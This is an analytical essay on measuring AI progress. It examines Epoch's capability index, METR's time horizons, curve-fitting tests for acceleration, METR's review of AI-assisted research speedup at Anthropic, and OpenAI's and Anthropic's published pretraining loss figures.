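| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 (156.1–161.2) | 30 | 15 (11 to 20) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 24 | 17 (13 to 21) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 6 | 15 (11 to 19) |

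The last column is easy to calculate because GPT-5 is one of the two models that define the scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that those two have no uncertainty and that every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The pace is therefore a model's distance from GPT-5 divided by the time between their releases, and the same calculation for each end of the model's interval gives the uncertainty in the pace.

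The pace calculated from only the two latest records was 2 points a year in October 2025 and 24 six weeks later. Neither number was good evidence of a change, although the first might have suggested that progress had nearly stopped. The first has an interval from −7 to 15, which includes the long-run pace of 14. The second has an interval from about 1 to 47 if the errors for GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro are independent. From December onwards, the pace since GPT-5 stayed between 12 and 17.

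Scores appeared to plateau again in the summer of 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in July and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6, both slightly below Claude Fable 5. By 1 September the record had stood for twelve weeks, while Epoch's trend line had risen by about three points. Then GPT-6 Astra came out and scored 167, nearly two points above the line.

From GPT-5 to Astra, the pace was about 16 points a year. Astra's value comes from a later edition than the others. If the change of edition moved Astra's value by 2.5 points, the pace over the thirteen months since GPT-5 would change by only about 2 points a year. The pace between Fable 5 and Astra, which came out less than three months apart, would change by about 11 points a year.

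The time needed to detect a slowdown depends on its size. By a rough calculation, if the frontier's pace halved from 14 points a year to 7, new records would be 3.5 points below the old trend after six months. Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next record extends about that far below the trend in autumn 2026, so a new record would have only an even chance of falling below the interval. The chance would reach four in five after about nine months, when the shortfall would be about 5.3 points. By the same calculation, a complete stop would take four or five months to detect, and a 25% slowdown would take a year and a half.

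These estimates assume that the old trend is known exactly and that someone knows when the slowdown began, so detecting a real slowdown takes longer. Three months is too short to judge the pace of the frontier on this index. Six months of data can reveal that progress has stopped, but it takes most of a year to tell that its pace has halved.

Because the trend uses only record-setting models, the first sign that progress had stopped would be a long wait for the next record. Astra scored above the trend line, so a model barely better than Astra would still have fallen inside the prediction interval in mid-November 2026, when the interval ran from about 165 to 174. If the interval keeps widening and rising as it has, its lower edge will not pass 167 until late January 2027. A new record from one of the November models would therefore not by itself rule out a slowdown.

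### Whether a point always means the same amount

All these calculations assume that a point represents the same amount of ability anywhere on the scale. Epoch says that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, though it accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. Lewis (2026) disagrees, arguing in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, so progress that looks "faster" or "slower" may only reflect the scale. He gives the example of a school test, where someone who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but nobody would call them 50% better.

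The units of the index come from the S-curve its makers chose. Suppose a model scores 50% on a test, its successor scores 88% a year later, and the next scores 98% a year after that. On the logistic curve, the gains are 2.0 and 1.9 units, so progress was steady. If the score instead rises in a straight line with ability until it reaches 100%, the gains are 38 and 10 points, so progress slowed to about a quarter of its earlier pace. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes on their data, and each explained about 87% of the variation in the scores, so the data gave no good reason to prefer either.

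The example exaggerates the problem for a real index, because a harder test would usually measure the second gain in the middle of its range, where the two curves are more alike. Lewis himself considers the choice of curve a relatively minor issue. Replacing every model's ECI with its rank changes little overall, since the two correlate at about 0.97.

Lewis worries more about changes in the tests. People design tests to separate the best current models, and since 2024 many new ones have focused on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. If those skills now count for more in the index, reasoning models will appear to have gained more general ability than they have. In Epoch's data, he found that tests released since the start of 2024 had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. WeirdML, a single test whose slope can't change in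 this way, showed no acceleration in 2024.

Lewis suspects a similar effect in METR's results. METR's suite combines very short software actions with longer tasks, and the longer ones probably separate models more sharply. The horizons began to grow faster at about the point where the best models moved from the short actions to the longer tasks. If he is right, the faster growth on METR's chart does not independently confirm the faster growth of the ECI, because a change in the tests could have caused both.

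Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Newer tests may really be sharper, in which case the formula would be right to estimate steeper slopes and would still measure the models' abilities correctly. But his argument weakens the comparison between 14 and 6 points a year, because the tests changed between the two periods. It matters less for the steady pace from GPT-5 to Fable 5, which covers ten months and one generation of tests, although the mix of tests was changing then too.

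The shape of a chart also depends on its units. The frontier rises in a straight line on the ECI and exponentially on METR's chart, but Lewis argues that the two charts show essentially the same progress on different vertical scales. He thinks the time people need for a task probably grows exponentially with its difficulty, so that each doubling of the horizon represents a similar gain in ability. If ability were instead proportional to the horizon, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which more than doubled the horizon, would have added more ability than all earlier progress in AI.

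Ho and colleagues ran into the problem when they extended their data back to GPT-3. They estimated a gain of 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although many people had found the earlier gain more impressive. They suggested that people noticed the later gain less because many other models came out along the way, and that the estimates for early models were unreliable. Lewis argues instead that the units were never equal. More test scores of the same kind can't resolve the disagreement, because it is about how to convert scores into ability.

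Some conclusions hold however the scale is stretched, as long as a higher number still means a better model. The order of the models stays the same, and so do the dates on which models set records. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached 157.3 in July 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro had been the first model to pass that score, in March, so Kimi K3 was about four and a half months behind the frontier. Stretching the scale doesn't change that lag, because it depends only on the order of the models and the two dates.

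The models' ranking is still subject to ordinary errors. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 are less than a point apart, with intervals about six points wide, so the data can't establish which is better. Giving some tests more weight could also reverse their order. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one test into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index.

A claim about the pace of progress is safe if it names the scale used. The September ECI rose by 14 points a year among record-setting reasoning models, and anyone can compare later editions with that figure. The increase does not show that ability itself grew more than twice as fast as before, and a fall to 7 points a year would not mean the models were improving half as fast.

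A complete halt in progress is therefore easier to establish than a gradual slowdown. If new models stop beating old ones on hard tests, no change of scale can turn that into progress. But if they keep improving by shrinking amounts on one scale, the gains may be constant or even growing on another. To judge how much better a new model is, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking specific milestones and comparing its sample outputs side by side with an older model's.

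## Testing whether the trend is speeding up, steady or flattening

The frontier gained an average of about 16 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, but that could come from steady progress or from a fast start and a slow finish. Picking the curve that fits the scores most closely doesn't show which happened, because a curve with more adjustable parameters nearly always fits better.

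### Predicting the later scores

Analysts test whether a trend is speeding up, steady or flattening by fitting different curves to the scores of early models only and checking the predictions against later scores. Suppose the best score on an index is 100, then 104, 109 and 115 at three-month intervals. A quadratic curve fits all four scores exactly, while the best straight line misses each by half a point. For the next two quarters, the quadratic predicts 122 and 130, and the line predicts 119.5 and 124.5.

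If the actual scores are 120 and 125, the line is off by 0.5 points each time and the curve by 2 and 5 points, so the apparent acceleration was probably noise. If they are 122 and 130, the line is too low by 2.5 and 5.5 points, and the acceleration looks real. Two scores are weak evidence either way, so analysts repeat the test with more of the data each time and average the errors.

This method can only recognise a bend after it has happened. Nothing in the scores up to mid-2024 showed that reasoning models were coming.

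### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies the method to four measures. The first is the ECI, with data going back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the second is the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch built the third from results on individual questions in FrontierMath and several other mathematics tests. The fourth uses WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

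Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, *t* is time, and the fit chooses the other values.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | *a* + *bt* | the same gain every year |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | a jump and a new pace |
| Piecewise linear | one line, or a line with one break | at most one change of pace |
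| Log-augmented linear | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | a pace that rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | acceleration that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | a pace that rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | infinite growth at date *t*₀ |

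For the time horizon, which enters as a logarithm, the accelerating curves mean doubling times that keep getting shorter.

Each test began with at least four or five scores. Epoch fitted all eight curves, recorded how far their predictions were from the later scores, added the next score and repeated. The first fit used models up to June 2024 for the ECI and up to January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. A longer window would have been a harder test of forecasting, but there were only a few years of data.

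Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch prepared the data in four ways. One version used only record-setting models, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every day a score, one by carrying the last record forward and the other by drawing a line to the next record. The main conclusions held in all four.

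Three measures (the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index) gave strong evidence that progress since 2023 had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

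Several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures. To test the rankings, Epoch left out one score at a time, or a tenth of the days, and checked whether a different curve came first. It concluded that the data can't establish a precise growth rate. The data also don't show whether the pace changed once, around the end of 2024, or has kept increasing. The winning curve also benefited from hindsight, because Epoch already knew that reasoning models had mattered when it divided the models into two groups.

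On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests that this is because the test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Epoch also has only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so the comparison could easily have missed a change in slope. Lewis suspects that newer, sharper tests exaggerate the acceleration on the ECI, which would also explain why the two results differ.

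Epoch warns that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and developers have deliberately tried to improve performance. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. But WeirdML did not accelerate even though it is also a programming test that software can score, so easy checking can't fully explain which measures sped up.

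The study is weaker evidence about a ceiling because none of its eight candidate curves gradually approaches a limit. Six can only keep a steady pace or speed up. The other two, the reasoning split and the piecewise line, could have switched to a slower pace but did not on these data.

### Why a coming ceiling barely shows

Growth that will eventually level off can look exponential for a long time. The usual example is the logistic curve, the S-shape that section 2 used for test scores. Applied to the time horizon, it is

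*y* = *K*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

where *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the initial growth rate and *m* is the date when the horizon reaches half the ceiling. Long before *m*, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost the same as the exponential *K*e^(*r*(*t* − *m*)). Dividing the logistic curve by this exponential gives

1/(1 + e^(*r*(*t* − *m*))) = 1 − *y*/*K*

A logistic curve that has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling is below the exponential it initially followed by the same fraction *p*. For example, at 5% of its ceiling, the curve is 5% below that exponential.

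Suppose the ceiling is 800 hours (20 working weeks), the horizon is now 40 hours, and the doubling time was four months at the start of the curve.

| Share of ceiling | Months from now | Horizon, logistic | Horizon, exponential | Growth rate, share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 40 hours | 42 hours | 95% |
| 10% | 4 | 80 hours | 89 hours | 90% |
| 20% | 9 | 160 hours | 200 hours | 80% |
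| 50% | 17 | 400 hours | 800 hours | 50% |
| 80% | 25 | 640 hours | 3,200 hours | 20% |

METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so in this example a single horizon would not be distinguishable from the exponential until about 17 months from now, when the model is already halfway to the ceiling.

Comparing several models on the same tasks helps because some of their errors cancel, but a slowdown is still hard to detect because the growth rate falls slowly at first. After nine months, the doubling time has lengthened only from four months to five. Both values are well within the range consistent with the scatter of the five 2025 models in section 4, which ran from about two and a half months to eight and a half. A six-month forecasting test wouldn't do much better. Even if an analyst fitted both curves perfectly today, the two forecasts for six months later would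 be 104 and 119 hours.

For the same reason, a good exponential fit can't rule out a ceiling. When the horizon is 40 hours, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 4,000 hours is only 1% below the exponential. This helps explain why Moss's four curves fit METR's past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A steady doubling time is evidence against a ceiling only one doubling away, because the percentage growth rate on a logistic curve would already have fallen by half.

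If progress depends on spending that suddenly stops growing, the trend could also bend within months, and we couldn't predict this from earlier scores. Knowing what drives the trend can therefore be more useful than finding the curve that best fits past scores.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January figures, estimates that the time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. The Information reported a doubling time from METR's November update that still implied tenfold growth.

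### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The public frontier has advanced at a fairly steady pace on the ECI since GPT-5. Anthropic's internal data suggest that the company's own progress has sped up more recently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed account of this speedup by outsiders with access to internal data, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

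Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff worked at Anthropic for the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. According to thezvi, METR had access to test scores for unreleased models, training computation, measures of progress in pretraining and reinforcement learning, headcount, staff surveys and the amount of code written. Brinsa noted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

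The main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the later trend as 29 points a year, which by METR's ratio puts the earlier pace at about 15.

The technical card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had put the ratio at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR explained its own estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. For unreleased models, METR could use the date when most Anthropic employees gained access.

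The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores. When METR changed its assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Overall, METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times that rate would not be surprising. This judgment rests partly on unpublished evidence, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

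METR lists possible errors in both directions, given in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR may have overestimated the acceleration if it gave too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's focus on verifiable tasks, or to reasons why Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually slow. It may have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates have risen further, if automating more research speeds up progress again, or if the AECI has understated gains in real-world impact.

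### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI's help accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and other causes account for about 0.2. METR thinks those other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

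Staff gave much larger estimates of AI's effect on their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity differs from the company's pace.

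The polls and METR's estimate could be compatible. Suppose half the time needed to build a better model goes on staff work and half on waiting for training runs. If AI makes the staff work 12 times faster, the whole process takes 54% as long, so progress is only about 1.8 times as fast. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now try far more ideas. But if all those ideas need the same scarce computers, researchers will lose much of the time saved to waiting for them.

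Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) applied standard economic models to this figure and estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that a line of code was as useful and as concise as before, so the true effect is smaller if agents write longer programs for the same job. The estimate is Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with it.

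METR also looked for obstacles that might slow progress over the next 12 months, such as limits on algorithmic progress, data, or compute for training and experiments, and found no evidence of significant ones. This finding is the most direct evidence in the assessment against an approaching ceiling, but METR isn't confident in it. Its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted the details.

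### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so outsiders can't recalculate the 80% attribution or tell how strongly the evidence supports it.

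Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a separate analysis from Anthropic in the coming weeks.

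The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report show how much outsiders can miss. The public version said that AI was not yet speeding up the company's research by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

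METR has disclosed some pressures on its independence. It could lose access later if it criticises a company's redactions, and one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. However, according to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it had not set out to confirm one.

### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

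Anthropic may simply have caught up with OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, that each company's progress sped up only once. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and for a while most frontier models were OpenAI's. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. If that happened because large-scale reinforcement learning took effect later at Anthropic, it isn't evidence that AI-assisted research has caused a new acceleration.

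This would explain why the public frontier has stayed so close to its old trend. A company behind the frontier can double its pace without moving the frontier until it catches up. METR's finding about training computation doesn't rule this out, because Anthropic could have moved computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning without making the total grow faster. METR saw the figures for each kind of training, but those figures aren't public.

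OpenAI's pace from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was close to Epoch's longer trend, which also supports nostalgebraist's explanation. If AI-assisted research doubles a developer's pace, OpenAI should have shown a second bend too, unless its staff gain less from AI or it had not yet released its best models.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case the company was less far behind than it appeared and 1.4 is probably closer to the truth. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case including them could hide a real acceleration.

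The combined growth rate of several companies can also rise when no single company's rate does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows this with revenue. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covers. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the combined rate rose because Anthropic became a larger share of the total. The capability frontier can speed up similarly when a faster-improving developer takes the lead.

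Capabilities may instead have jumped once, with Claude Mythos. thezvi notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models are evidence against this, because they stay on the faster trend. But dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and this also fit the data quite well. If this is right, part of the measured acceleration came from introducing a larger family of models, which Anthropic may not be able to do every year.

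Faster progress may also come from more people and more experiments. One Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. METR says that, because of diminishing returns, a clear acceleration would be surprising unless inputs other than training computation had increased notably. Its published finding rules out faster growth in training computation, but not in staff or in the computation used for experiments. If these inputs explain the acceleration, the pace should fall back when the company stops expanding them so quickly.

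### What would separate these explanations

Anthropic's next public models should be most useful for testing whether the speedup was a single jump. If it was, the company's pace would return to about 15 points a year, rather than the 29 expected if the faster trend continues. By the rough calculation in section 5, a difference of 14 points a year takes four or five months to detect. This estimate assumes that a point on Anthropic's index is about as large as a point on Epoch's, and that the company doesn't hold back its best models.

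Distinguishing METR's account from dprkay's mixture of a jump and a faster slope would take much longer, about a year and a half, because their predictions are close. If both start from about 15 points a year, METR's account predicts a future pace of 29 points a year and dprkay's predicts 25. Anthropic could shorten the wait by publishing the AECI results for every model and task, so that others could try different break dates and curves.

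If the catch-up explanation is right, Anthropic's pace should stay roughly constant after its one bend, and OpenAI's should not double again. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, Anthropic's pace should keep increasing as its models get better at research, and other developers that use agents heavily should accelerate too. The November results from Kinniment and colleagues cover only public models, so they can't show whether the best internal models are pulling ahead.

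To separate AI's contribution from that of hiring and spending, outsiders would need Anthropic's yearly figures for research staff and for the computation used in experiments and in each kind of training. A controlled comparison would be better, and would measure AI's effect on research far more directly than emoji votes or lines of code. Anthropic could give randomly chosen research teams the newest internal model several weeks before the others, then compare how much the teams improve the same small model with the same computation.

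## Whether the main training methods are running out of gains

Test scores combine the effects of pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute, so they can keep rising after one of the three has stopped producing gains. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements of their models taken after pretraining but before reinforcement learning. Outsiders can use these figures to check two earlier claims of a plateau, which were made when only the companies had such evidence.

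### Two claims of a plateau

In late 2024, news outlets reported that larger pretraining runs at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had produced disappointing models. An article from the news agency AFP in Hürriyet Daily News, *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?*, described a growing belief in Silicon Valley that adding computing power and text no longer improved models quickly. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said the "bigger is better" approach was bound to reach a limit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X, "There is no wall," but did not elaborate. In policy research, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were basing AI laws on the power of pretraining just as evidence grew that pretraining was faltering.

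Most of the evidence came from insiders, but public scores also show that progress had been slow. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by less than four points in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It then rose by 20 points in the less than 14 months to GPT-5. The reports described the recent past fairly well, but they appeared after OpenAI had released its first reasoning models, and much faster progress followed.

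The computer scientist Cal Newport raised the question again in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, published in August 2025, two weeks after the release of GPT-5. He described GPT-5 as slightly better than its predecessors at some things and worse at others. More than 4,000 users had signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o. Newport's explanation was that bigger models and additional training text brought smaller gains after GPT-4, so developers turned to post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and other refinements after pretraining. He thought post-training could improve products gradually but would not bring more leaps like GPT-3 and GPT-4.

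GPT-5 was a small improvement on the models just before it. Epoch AI's index gives o3 (April 2025) a score of 146.8, o3-pro (June) 148.8 and GPT-5 (August) 150. GPT-5 scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4, but intermediate releases had already achieved most of that gain.

Newport's forecast did badly, at least in mathematics and programming. Within 13 months, GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points more than GPT-5 and solved all but one of the scored problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. His account of pretraining fits the later evidence much better.

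### What log-perplexity measures

Log-perplexity, which developers also call pretraining loss, is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *N* is the number of tokens in the test text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position *i*, having read the tokens before it. Perplexity itself is e^*L*.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, so *L* is their average, 0.83, and the perplexity is 2.3. If a better model raises the last probability from 0.1 to 0.2, *L* falls to 0.66. If it raises the first from 0.9 to 0.99 instead, *L* falls only to 0.81. Large improvements therefore have to come from tokens that the model predicts poorly.

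Log-perplexity is in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give bits, and a number 1.44 times as large for the same predictions. OpenAI treats log-perplexity as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, which developers normally calculate in nats, so its figures are probably in nats per token. If so, GPT-3.5's 0.99 is a perplexity of 2.7, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 is a perplexity of 2.1. If the figures were in bits, the perplexities would be 2.0 and 1.7, but each fall in log-perplexity would be the same relative size.

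Small differences in log-perplexity matter because they add up across tokens. GPT-4o's log-perplexity is 0.143 nats per token higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's, which comes to 14.3 nats over 100 tokens. Astra therefore assigns a typical 100-token passage about 1.6 million times the probability that GPT-4o does.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's log-perplexity figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI tested the models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training.

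Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which compared OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The Chinese technology site Machine Heart (机器之心, 2026) listed the numbers in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
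| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

Zvi Mowshowitz read OpenAI's chart as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and a steep improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. The numbers mostly support his reading. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025, log-perplexity fell by about 0.01, compared with 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The exception is GPT-4.5, a larger model whose loss was clearly lower.

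The date of the bend also matches. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, the month GPT-5.3 Codex came out, and by 0.156 a year afterwards. That is 7.1 times as fast, though 机器之心 reports METR's estimate as a range of about four to ten times as fast. thezvi also put GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, close to GPT-4.5. If that is right, most of the fall came in the seven months after April.

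For more than two years, the loss of most OpenAI models hardly changed while their test scores rose a great deal. Between GPT-4o and o3, log-perplexity fell by 0.002 and the AECI rose by 22 points. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test text, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

Reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of this rise, but the figures can't show how much. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers increased reinforcement learning, began using more inference compute and trained models to write out their reasoning.

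The flat loss doesn't prove that pretraining research had stopped producing results, either. A developer that finds a more efficient method can train a better model at the same cost, or it can train an equally good one more cheaply, which leaves the loss level.

GPT-4.5 helps explain the reports of late 2024. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its AECI score was ten points higher, so the larger pretraining run produced a better model. But o1, whose loss was the same as GPT-4o's, scored five and a half points higher than GPT-4.5. Developers had therefore found a more productive way to spend additional money. OpenAI hasn't published how much computation went into each model, so outsiders still can't tell whether GPT-4.5 gained less than earlier models for the same proportional increase in computation, which is how section 1 defined a weakening method.

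The same fall in loss does not always bring the same rise in test scores. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by ten points. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points, before counting any gains from reinforcement learning, but the score rose by 27. Some of GPT-4.5's gain may have come from better post-training, and the same fall in loss may raise scores less at some levels of loss than at others. According to 机器之心, METR likewise found that the ECI's rise had sped up much less than the fall in loss, which suggests that the relationship is unstable.

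OpenAI puts more weight on the link. Pachocki writes that the company had posed open mathematics problems to its models for over a year, and that groundbreaking results began once it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured, the unreleased model's successors would enter that range in about two and a half months and leave it about six weeks later. But the correlation in time is weak evidence for a threshold, because reinforcement learning, tools and budgets were improving in the same period. thezvi asks how much of the link simply reflects everything getting better over time.

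### Doubts about the shape of the curve

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how it was measured. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out text is small.

A small test text makes each model's loss less certain. But every model predicts the same text, so the effect of an unusually easy or hard sample partly cancels in the trend, as the effect of METR's choice of tasks does. Newer models may also be more familiar with this kind of text, which is harder to rule out. If OpenAI trained them on more code like its own, their loss on the snapshot would fall faster than their loss on mathematics or ordinary prose. OpenAI could check this by publishing the same curve for several kinds of text.

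According to thezvi, OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, that it introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens and a model's loss is 0.91 per token, for a total of 910 nats. If a new tokenizer divides the same file into 900 longer tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the loss per token rises to 1.01. This could have hidden a real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It can't explain the flat stretch from GPT-4o to o3, because those models came after the change.

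Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text would avoid this problem, because the byte count doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested such a measure for comparing companies. He also reported that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's text with OpenAI's tokenizer, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This means a second company's model reached a loss well below GPT-4.5's, so low losses are not unique to OpenAI's training data. The check is weaker because Microsoft had access to the test text.

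OpenAI acknowledges several of these limits. It says that companies use different test texts and training data, and that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any useful task or capture the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. Pachocki chose the company's codebase because OpenAI relies most on perplexity measured there to judge its pretraining. He attributes the steep fall in perplexity in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work.

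Anthropic's loss curve provides a partial check. Kaplan warns that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell to 0.243 for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, or 0.023 a year, about 1.3 times the earlier pace. If the second period ends instead with Anthropic's best unreleased model, at 0.225 in November, the decline is 0.031 a year, about 1.7 times the earlier pace.

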